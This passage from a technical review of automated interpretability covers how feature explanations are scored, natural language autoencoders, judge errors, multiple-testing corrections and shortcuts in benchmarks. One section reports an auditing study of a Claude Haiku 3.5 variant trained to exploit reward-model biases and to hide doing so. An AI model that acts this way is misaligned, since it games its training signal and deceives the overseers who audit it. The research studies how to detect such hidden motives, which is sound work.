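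In detection, a judge reads the description and a whole excerpt, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the program also marks some tokens in the excerpt, and the judge decides whether they are the ones on which the feature is active. The costs below are for 100 excerpts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
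|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |

The human ratings covered only 81 features, so the differences in the last column may not be meaningful, but the cheaper scores are clearly not much worse. Scoring still costs far more than writing the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their proposer could describe a million features for $200, while scoring them all by detection would cost nearly $6,000.

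Comparing a description's fuzzing and detection scores can show what the description is missing. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank", but only in texts about rivers, and the description is just "the word 'bank'". The judge will do well at fuzzing, since it can tell whether the right word is marked. It will do worse at detection if some excerpts use "bank" in the financial sense, because it will predict that the feature is active there too. A description that scores much higher on fuzzing than on detection probably names the right word but leaves out the context.

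### Which excerpts the proposer reads

Showing a proposer only a feature's strongest activations can suggest too narrow a meaning. Suppose a feature is most active on "Paris" and less active on the names of other European capitals. A proposer that reads only the top excerpts will write "Paris". If it reads excerpts from the whole range of activations, it may write "European capitals" or "places", which is too broad.

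Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly were concise and good at ruling out text on which the feature was inactive, but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range of activation covered more of these and scored better on average, though they were sometimes too vague to be useful. The researchers tested each description on excerpts from all ten levels of activation. Testing only on the strongest excerpts would have hidden these misses, because the narrower descriptions are accurate there.

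The source of the text also affects which features can be explained. In a sample of ten million tokens, 15% of the features in one large autoencoder were never active, so a proposer would have had no activations to describe. In text closer to the autoencoder's training data, about 1% were never active.

Choosing excerpts is harder when a unit has several unrelated meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If the top excerpts all concern Socrates, the proposer will miss Los Angeles. A test on randomly chosen text probably won't reveal the mistake, because both subjects are rare and the sample may contain neither. In that case, a judge could get a perfect score by always answering "inactive", without reading the description.

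An alternative to scoring descriptions with yes-or-no answers is to show a model three excerpts, with low, medium and high activation, and have it rank them using only the description. Researchers tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and an incorrect one that reversed the high and medium activations. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while scores based on yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22.

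Zhang and Wang then applied the ranking test to more than 600 sparse autoencoders. The model ranked all three excerpts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give 16.7%. The gap is small, but it affects the features that matter most for summarizing what a network is doing.

### Splitting and revising explanations

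*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for explaining neurons with several meanings. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions based on the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, keeping every plausible pattern. It then splits these descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in comments". A program groups similar conditions by their embeddings and picks one from each group as an explanation. GPT-4o revises each explanation for up to five rounds. In each round, it uses the earlier versions and their simulation scores to write eight new candidates, and the program keeps the best.

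The researchers tried this on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The method found between two and six meanings per neuron on average, and revision raised the simulation score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average score rose from 0.517 to 0.619. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds of revision.

These results support revising explanations, but they provide little evidence about splitting neurons, because both versions of the method split them and differed only in the revision step. Some of the gain may also come from selection. If the same texts guide the revisions and provide the final score, the best of up to 40 candidates will look somewhat better than it is.

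NeuronScope's separate explanations of a neuron may not always correspond to separate meanings. An older method described one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B as responding to the names of certain US cities with universities, such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope divided this into three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each includes the one before it, so they look more like guesses about how general a single meaning is. For another neuron, one of the original descriptions was about words like "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final explanations mentioned calculation.

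Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, also revise explanations in rounds, but for networks that process images. Their method creates its own test inputs, so it isn't limited to the examples in a dataset:

1. The program starts a scoreboard with ten category names from a large image dataset. Five are the ones that activate the neuron most, and five are random.
2. Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
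3. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the program adds the neuron's average activation on them to the scoreboard.
4. After ten rounds, Llama proposes a more general concept based on the three best, and the program tests that too. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

For one neuron, the starting categories included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the method arrived at "weightlifting". The more general proposal, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

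On average, Llama proposed the winning label for 25% of neurons, and the other winning labels came from the starting list. The researchers scored the labels by AUC, which here is the chance that a generated picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random control image does. LINE averaged 0.95, and the best of three other methods averaged 0.84.

LINE and this benchmark use the same image generator, which gives LINE an advantage. Its scores fell when the researchers gave it a different generator, although it still did better than the other methods. They also measured how well each label predicted its neuron's activations across a whole dataset of existing images, using another model to judge how well each image fit the label. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the next-best method. So a label can name something that reliably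 activates a neuron and still explain very little of its behavior.

One reason may be that LINE looks for the single concept with the highest score. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that the search may explore only one meaning of a neuron that has several. The search can also fail if none of the starting categories is related to what the neuron detects, as happened with a feature for graduation gowns and caps.

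### Turning activations into text

All these methods describe one unit at a time, so a researcher has to choose which unit to study. A natural language autoencoder instead describes everything encoded in the whole list of numbers that one layer passes to the next at a particular token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

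It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to produce h again. Training minimizes the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. The original model doesn't change.

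To measure success, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE continued to rise. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be tracking at the end of a passage. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

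The explanations have suggested at least one useful hypothesis. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the answer's language long before the answer began, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. They would have struggled to find this by asking the model a specific question, because nobody knew what to ask.

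Another, more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because the study had listed a preference for chocolate. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

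Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with the new tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of investigations without access to the training data. Agents without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The new tool mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already noticed to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks they found.

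The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. When an explanation mentioned reward-model biases, the idea could have come from the verbalizer's memory rather than from the activation. However, explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. This is some evidence against memory being the only source, since the layer should then have made less difference. An auditor may not care where a correct hint came from, as long as other evidence can confirm it.

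### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. In one example, the text concerned Korean historical records, and the explanation named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often correct than names and quotations. Statements that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The researchers advise reading the explanations for themes and checking the findings by other methods.

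False statements about the text are easy to catch because the text is available, but statements about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to check. Those statements are the main reason to use the method, and we don't know whether they are invented at a similar rate.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations. Some of the unsupported claims may not be errors, because the explanations often predict what comes next, and the preceding text can't support a prediction even if it accurately describes the activation. But other claims were plainly wrong. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn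 Grizzell, and the explanation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The same explanations were still informative. A model that read only an explanation could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Neither group found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful, but their results differed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The difference may be due to the models or to how each group counted claims.

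### Learning from existing labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use a more direct training signal. They took sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B that already had labels from a public collection. Each feature has a direction, the list of numbers that represents it in the model's activations. The researchers inserted this direction into a copy of Llama in place of a word and trained the copy to produce the label. The loss is

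L = −E[log p(label | direction, layer)]

which is small when the copy gives the existing label a high probability.

On features it hadn't seen before, the trained copy's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the existing labels for those features and 0.34 for reusing the label of the most similar training feature. A model can do better than the labels it learned from if their errors are partly random, because it learns what many labels have in common and doesn't reproduce each mistake. With just 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the test.

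Li and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than other models do. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way to explain the features of Llama-3.1-8B, reached a simulation score of 0.41. The gap was much larger for whole activations, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.21. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations rather than special self-knowledge, and the researchers also think this similarity predicts success.

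Training on labels rewards a model for reproducing what the original labeling method would have written. Random errors in the labels may average out, but systematic ones won't. If the labels are too narrow because they were based only on the excerpts with the strongest activations, the trained model will probably learn to write narrow labels too. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases, researchers should always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods.

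### Rebuilding an activation without describing it

Reconstruction does not depend on labels, but it can miss wrong descriptions. If a verbalizer wrote "Rome" for every activation about Paris and "Paris" for every activation about Rome, the reconstructor would learn the swap, and the error would be as small as with the correct names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly.

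Chalnev's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related method whose explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval result mostly confirmed that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

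A full swap like the one between Rome and Paris is unlikely in practice, because training starts from sensible summaries and penalizes large departures from them. This does much less to keep small details accurate. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this on one of Anthropic's released autoencoders by changing one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative and running the reconstructor again. The change noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But reconstruction also still worked after the explanations were paraphrased and collapsed when their main content words were hidden, which suggests that it depends on their general meaning.

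Many of the details the verbalizer writes don't seem to be in the activation. A classifier trained to read facts from activations was about three times less accurate for specific facts than for the general meaning. The verbalizer probably keeps writing names and quotations because it learned from summaries full of them, and the reward does little to discourage wrong ones.

Dingeto also found a more serious failure in small networks trained on artificial stories, where the correct content of each activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false words that the reconstructor relies on. One code used a detail that the network hadn't processed yet, so the words couldn't have described the activation. When an independently trained reconstructor was given the same explanations, it relied much less on the false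 words but still relied on the true ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own explanations and found little evidence of them. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which makes codes based on exact wording unlikely. This is weaker evidence against the kind that Dingeto found, because a good translation keeps the false noun. An independent reconstructor would be a better test.

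The reward can also ignore true and useful information. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but it doesn't help the reconstructor. The activation H and the guess u both have length 1, so the squared error is 2 − 2H·u. The best possible guess has an average error of

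2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that remain possible. Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the explanation.

Their solution, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the words "left or right" are enough to identify the original as right, and the verbalizer gets credit for them. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer badly written explanations. Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favor unsupported wording too.

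Dingeto trains the model under study with small additional classifiers to make chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A separate classifier can then check an explanation's claims about those facts. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, this check distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the special training. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, and the method can't check claims about anything else.

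## Testing hypotheses on unseen data

A hypothesis about a model's answers or a feature's activations predicts something about texts that the proposer hasn't read. Researchers can test that prediction in much the same way in either case:

1. Split the data by prompt, so that all the answers to one prompt go either to the proposer or to the test.
2. Fix the hypothesis, including its direction (which model gives the shorter answers, for example), before anyone looks at the test data. A reworded hypothesis is a new one and needs new data.
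3. Hide from the judge which model or collection each text came from.
4. Have the judge score held-out cases from both sides.
5. Correct for the number of hypotheses tested, including those that failed.
6. Report the size of the difference, and not only whether it is significant.

Each step removes one source of misleading results. The judge's mistakes are harder to remove, and their effect depends on whether they affect both sides of the comparison equally.

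### What the judge's errors do to a difference

Suppose the hypothesis is "includes a warning", which is true of 50% of model A's answers and 30% of model B's. The judge's sensitivity is the share of answers with a warning in which it finds one. Its specificity is the share of answers without a warning that it correctly rejects. If the true rate is p, the judge will report a rate of

m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

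If the true rate is p, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 gives a measured rate of 0.1 + 0.7p on average. True rates of 50% for A and 30% for B become measured rates of 45% and 31%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. As long as the error rates are the same for both models and the judge is better than chance, its errors can hide a real difference without creating a false one. Because these errors shrink gaps, they can't explain why D5's machine estimates were larger than the crowdworkers'.

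Now suppose both models include a warning in 30% of their answers, but A's answers are longer, which gives the judge more chances to mistake other text for a warning. The judge's specificity is 0.7 for A and still 0.9 for B. The measured rates are the same as before, 0.24 + 0.21 = 45% for A and 0.24 + 0.07 = 31% for B, even though the true rates are equal.

Researchers can tell the two situations apart by checking the judge against labels they trust, separately for each model. They can then solve the equation for p:

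p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical screening. In the first example, it recovers the true rates of 50% and 30%. But if we measured the judge's errors only on B's answers and applied them to both models, the correction would widen the false gap from 14 points to 20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about sharing one calibration in this way. The correction divides any mismatch by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is small when the judge is weak. If both are 0.6, the divisor is 0.2, so errors grow fivefold.

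Unequal errors are common enough to worry about. When a language model grades other models' answers, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to shared mistakes, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct.

A high overall score can hide large differences in a scorer's error rate between conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that decides whether a model has made unsupported claims about a city, film or scientist that doesn't exist. Six models answered under six conditions, most of which added a follow-up prompt. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% in one condition and 33.3% in another. These two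 rates are based on only 38 and 21 answers, and a test across all six conditions couldn't rule out equal rates.

A comparison on 300 matched cases gives better evidence. In the scorer's labels, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. When a separate language model labeled the answers as a reference, the difference was 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8), and a third model's labels also gave 2.3. No person labeled the answers, so the reference may be wrong, but the reported effect clearly depended on which model did the scoring. Two other comparisons kept their direction when the scorer changed.

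Crayton also tried the correction formula on one of those. It changed the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a wide interval of −14.6 to 19.7 because the error rates came from only 48 answers per condition. When the reference model labeled every matched case, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. Trusted labels for the cases being compared are better than a correction if researchers can get them.

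### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

Even an unbiased judge would accept some false hypotheses if it tested enough of them. Suppose five hypotheses have the p-values below, and we want to limit errors to 5%.

| p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.021 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

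The Bonferroni rule divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the limit for each p-value, so here it accepts only the first hypothesis. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule sorts the p-values and gives the i-th smallest of M a limit of 5% × i/M. It accepts the hypothesis with the largest p-value within its limit and all those with smaller p-values, four in this case.

Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below 5%, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false, below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict, so it makes sense when the hypotheses are leads that someone will follow up, while Bonferroni makes sense when a single false claim would cause serious problems.

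Both rules require researchers to count every hypothesis they tested on the held-out data, but not those they dropped before using it. If these were the five smallest p-values from 100 tested hypotheses, neither rule would accept any of them.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also doesn't cover every way in which tests can depend on each other, and hypotheses about the same model are often related. Madras and colleagues use a variant that is valid under any dependence. It converts each p-value into an e-value,

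E = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. An e-value is roughly the money a gambler would hold after starting with $1 and betting that the pattern is real. With K tests and a target rate α, the rule accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values if the smallest of those k is at least K/(kα).

The rule requires an e-value of 100 to accept one hypothesis out of five at 5%, but with κ = 0.5 a p-value of 0.003 gives an e-value of only about 9. The basic version of the rule would accept none of the five hypotheses in the table.

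Madras and colleagues applied a somewhat more powerful version, with a target false discovery rate of 10%, to the methods whose untested reports had such high error rates. The rate fell to around 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Part of this loss probably comes from using half the queries for testing rather than exploring.

Having to state the maximum number of hypotheses in advance also contributes, since a generous maximum means that every hypothesis needs more evidence to pass. DISCO instead uses the number it actually tested. To keep this from biasing the result, the standard version shows the model that picks the next hypothesis only a rough grade of the evidence so far, never the answers. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods at the same 10% target. The guarantee applies to the prompts that the system generates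 for each hypothesis, and a pattern may disappear when someone words the prompts differently.

### A complete test for two models

Pope and colleagues' procedure includes all six steps. It compares an original model with a modified one using three prompt banks: statements that express 135 personality traits and opinions, 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and the first words of sentences from Wikipedia (BOLD).

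The program first groups related prompts into clusters, so that the two models are compared on the same subject. The personality statements already come in 135 groups, and the program groups the prompts in the other two banks by their embeddings. Both models then answer the same prompts.

The proposer, GPT-5, reads 20 answers from each model for one cluster and writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how the models' answers differ. It is instructed to focus on differences in content more than style. The judge, a cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, receives this hypothesis with one held-out prompt and answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the hypothesis's description of the original model, and is not told which model wrote the answer.

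If the hypothesis is informative, the original model's answers should get higher ratings. A Mann–Whitney test compares every rating of an answer from one model with every rating of an answer from the other. The share of these pairs in which the original model's answer has the higher rating is the AUC, with ties counting as half. If the ratings carry no information, the AUC will be close to 0.5, with a standard error of about

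1/√(3N)

where N is the total number of ratings, half for each model. Finally, the program applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 5% to all the hypotheses from a prompt bank. It also computes the AUC on answers from other clusters, which shows whether the difference is confined to one subject.

Whether a hypothesis passes depends heavily on the number of ratings. With 135 hypotheses, the strictest significance threshold is 0.05/135. A hypothesis needs an AUC of about 0.72 to meet it with 80 ratings, but only 0.60 with 400. An AUC of 0.60 is not far from the 0.50 expected from guessing, so a significant result can describe a very weak tendency. The whole process cost about 9 cents per hypothesis, so ratings are cheap enough that this will often happen.

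### Telling the models apart without finding the change

Pope and colleagues first tried the procedure on planted differences. They gave one of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. They did this four times for each of 36 personas and looked at hypotheses from the 35 clusters about other personas.

On average, 98.8% of these clusters yielded a hypothesis that passed the test. But only 65% yielded one that described the planted persona.

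The remaining hypotheses were also very good at predicting which copy had written an answer, with an average AUC of 0.90, so they weren't false positives in the statistical sense. They usually described a related but less specific trait. For example, when a prompt asked about same-sex attraction, the ordinary copy spoke as a neutral AI, while the Hindu persona cited the Vedas. "Speaks as a neutral AI" would probably separate the two copies almost perfectly, but it would do so for nearly any persona, so a reader couldn't learn from it that the change involved religion.

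A high AUC is therefore good evidence that two models differ, but much weaker evidence that the hypothesis describes the change. Hypotheses that described the persona had a higher average AUC (0.96) than those that did not, but the two groups overlapped. The gap was wider on answers from other clusters (0.92 versus 0.82), so testing on new subjects helps somewhat in choosing between hypotheses.

Every run produced at least one hypothesis that described the persona, but the success rate ranged from 88% of clusters for a persona that wants to influence the world to 10% for one that opposes LGBTQ rights. The model may have been reluctant to play the second role. The 65% figure is approximate because another language model decided whether each hypothesis matched the persona. On a sample of 60, it agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of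 the time.

### Three real changes to a model

Pope and colleagues then examined three models modified by other methods. The first is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The second is the Llama 3 model with ten edited facts, and the third is a copy of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. The numbers are averages over three runs, and the AUCs are for the hypotheses that passed.

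| Change | Prompt bank | Tested | Passed | AUC, same cluster | AUC, other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Personality | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Edited facts | Personality | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | Personality | 135 | 0 | – | – |
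| | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The reasoning model stayed on topic and worked step by step, as expected. It also identified itself more often as an AI without personal goals and rejected harm more consistently. Pope and colleagues suspect that it acquired these behaviors from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained extensively on human feedback. The model with edited facts drifted into Eastern European politics, as described earlier, and tended to treat prompts as psychological tests, adding rating scales and diagnostic labels. It may have treated prompts this way because the edits used a rigid question format.

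The results depended heavily on the prompts, most clearly for the model trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses passed when the prompts were personality statements, but about ten did when the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia sentences. The model often left blanks, gave people the wrong profession or wrote something vague. Someone who had used only the personality prompts might have concluded that the training had no side effects.

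The zero result is still informative because the test was most sensitive for this model, with 400 ratings per hypothesis compared with 120 for the reasoning model and 200 for the edited one. It suggests that any change in personality was small, and that the procedure doesn't produce many false hypotheses when there is little to find.

The ten hypotheses are less secure, because the number that pass depends on the judge. Ten passed across the three prompt banks with Qwen as the judge, but only one passed with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two with GPT-5 nano. For the edited model, roughly half as many hypotheses passed with the other judges as with Qwen, while for the reasoning model the counts were similar with all three. The choice of judge seems to matter most when the change is subtle.

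The results for TruthfulQA may also look more certain than they are. Its 15 clusters have about 54 questions each, so hundreds of ratings must include many answers to the same questions. The Mann–Whitney test treats every rating as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small.

Pope and colleagues call a validated hypothesis true only in an operational sense, meaning that it is a plausible description that helps a separate judge identify which model wrote new answers to the same kind of prompt. This standard favors longer descriptions, because every added clue helps the judge. On prompts about narcissism, one hypothesis about the reasoning model had an AUC of 0.90, which fell to 0.75 when the researchers shortened the hypothesis to a single sentence. A language model produced the broader themes, such as the drift into politics, by summarizing the validated hypotheses, and the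 researchers didn't test these summaries.

### Passing a test without the hypothesis

The judge in these experiments might also succeed for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. If one model often leaves its answers unfinished, the judge may assign those answers to whichever model sounds worse in the description, whatever else the description contains. A high AUC would then show only that the answers are easy to tell apart, but it would be wrongly counted as evidence for the hypothesis.

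Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a problem of this kind in tests of explanations for sparse autoencoder features. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, using data from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such explanations and their scores. In these runs, a language model had to decide whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the explanation.

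The language models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on excerpts where the feature is active and the accuracy on excerpts where it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that answered yes if the middle token was marked and no otherwise scored 0.979 without using the explanation.

The rule works because of how the program prepared the excerpts. It cut a window of 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which put the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of active excerpts. The marks in active excerpts cover the most active tokens, so they nearly always include the ninth. Inactive excerpts had no active tokens, so the program marked random positions instead. It reset the random number generator for each one, so all the inactive excerpts for a feature were marked at the same positions, which almost never included the ninth.

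The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the current version of the program, assuming that the older runs had worked the same way. This assumption affects only the positions of the marks in inactive excerpts. If the program had placed those marks at random each time, they would sometimes have landed on the middle token, and the rule would have scored 0.880 on average. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would have beaten the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

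The exact score of the middle-token rule is in doubt, but a rule that only counted the marks avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on where the marks were. Inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9, and the counting rule scored 0.969. So it's fairly certain that a rule could pass these tests without the explanation.

The language models rarely followed the middle-token rule on excerpts where it gives the wrong answer, though Chen found only 16 such excerpts for each of three models. In 11 of them, the feature was active but the middle token was unmarked, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10. In the other five, the middle token was marked but the feature was inactive, and the models rejected all five. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features for which the counting rule also did well.

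The shortcut matters even if no model took it, because with it we could score above 0.838 on these excerpts without any explanation. A score of 0.838 is therefore not strong support for an explanation here.

Chen then built a fairer test using simulation. Each new excerpt was 64 tokens of ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its average simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

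On the original excerpts, Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features, but a rule that predicted activity only on the middle token scored about 0.72. The lower score on the new excerpts is much better evidence that the explanations are informative, because only the explanations seem able to produce it. The features ranked similarly on both sets of excerpts, with a correlation of 0.73, so the middle-token shortcut may have inflated the original scores without changing which features looked best.

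OpenAI's original neuron data contains a different shortcut. Each neuron's file lists the five texts that activate it most strongly before the random ones. Predicting activity everywhere in the first five texts and nowhere else gives an average simulation score of 0.227 on the 400 neurons Chen sampled, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 didn't have access to the order, but the comparison shows that a simulator can get a respectable score by identifying which texts activate a neuron, without identifying which words in them do so.

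### When the settings matter more than the subject

Researchers also use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, assuming that better designs have features that are easier to explain. The scores must therefore stay roughly the same when arbitrary details of the test change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed four such details: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. They also compared three autoencoder designs with everything else fixed.

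They then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance in the scores. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations are on texts that fit its explanation. These are the percentages for Pythia-160M, a small language model:

| Score | Texts | Random draw | Explaining model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
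| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

On a larger model, Apertus-8B, the design accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores and at most 3% in the others.

The shares depend on which options the researchers chose. The texts ranged from Wikipedia to computer code, while the three designs are fairly similar, which somewhat favored a larger share for the texts. A feature may also behave differently in code, in which case a changed score is not an error. Neither objection applies to the random draw, which takes different examples from the same collection and should not affect the score at all.

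For one feature of Pythia-160M, five draws of excerpts led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The difference must therefore come mostly from the excerpts used for scoring, so comparing the wording of two explanations can't show whether their scores are reliable.

Averaging over many features often hides such swings, but not always. Across the five draws, the average simulation score of about 240 features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. A researcher who tested two designs on one draw each could find a large gap caused only by the draws. Average detection scores were much steadier, between 0.61 and 0.63, although the ranking of individual features still changed from draw to draw.

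Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring on several draws and computing

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score from draw to draw and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise. The study's cutoff for reliability is 0.5. For simulation, the ICC was about zero on both models, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. These results come from one scoring model and one layer of each network, and other setups may well be more stable.

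### Controls to ask for

A reader who wants to know whether a held-out result supports a particular sentence should look for the following:

- **A comparison with nothing to find.** Running the whole procedure on two identical models, or on answers with the model labels shuffled, should produce almost no accepted hypotheses. This catches leaks between the proposer's data and the test, and mistakes in the statistics.
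- **A swapped hypothesis.** The judge should do much worse when it receives a hypothesis from an unrelated comparison. If it does nearly as well, the original wording contributed little.
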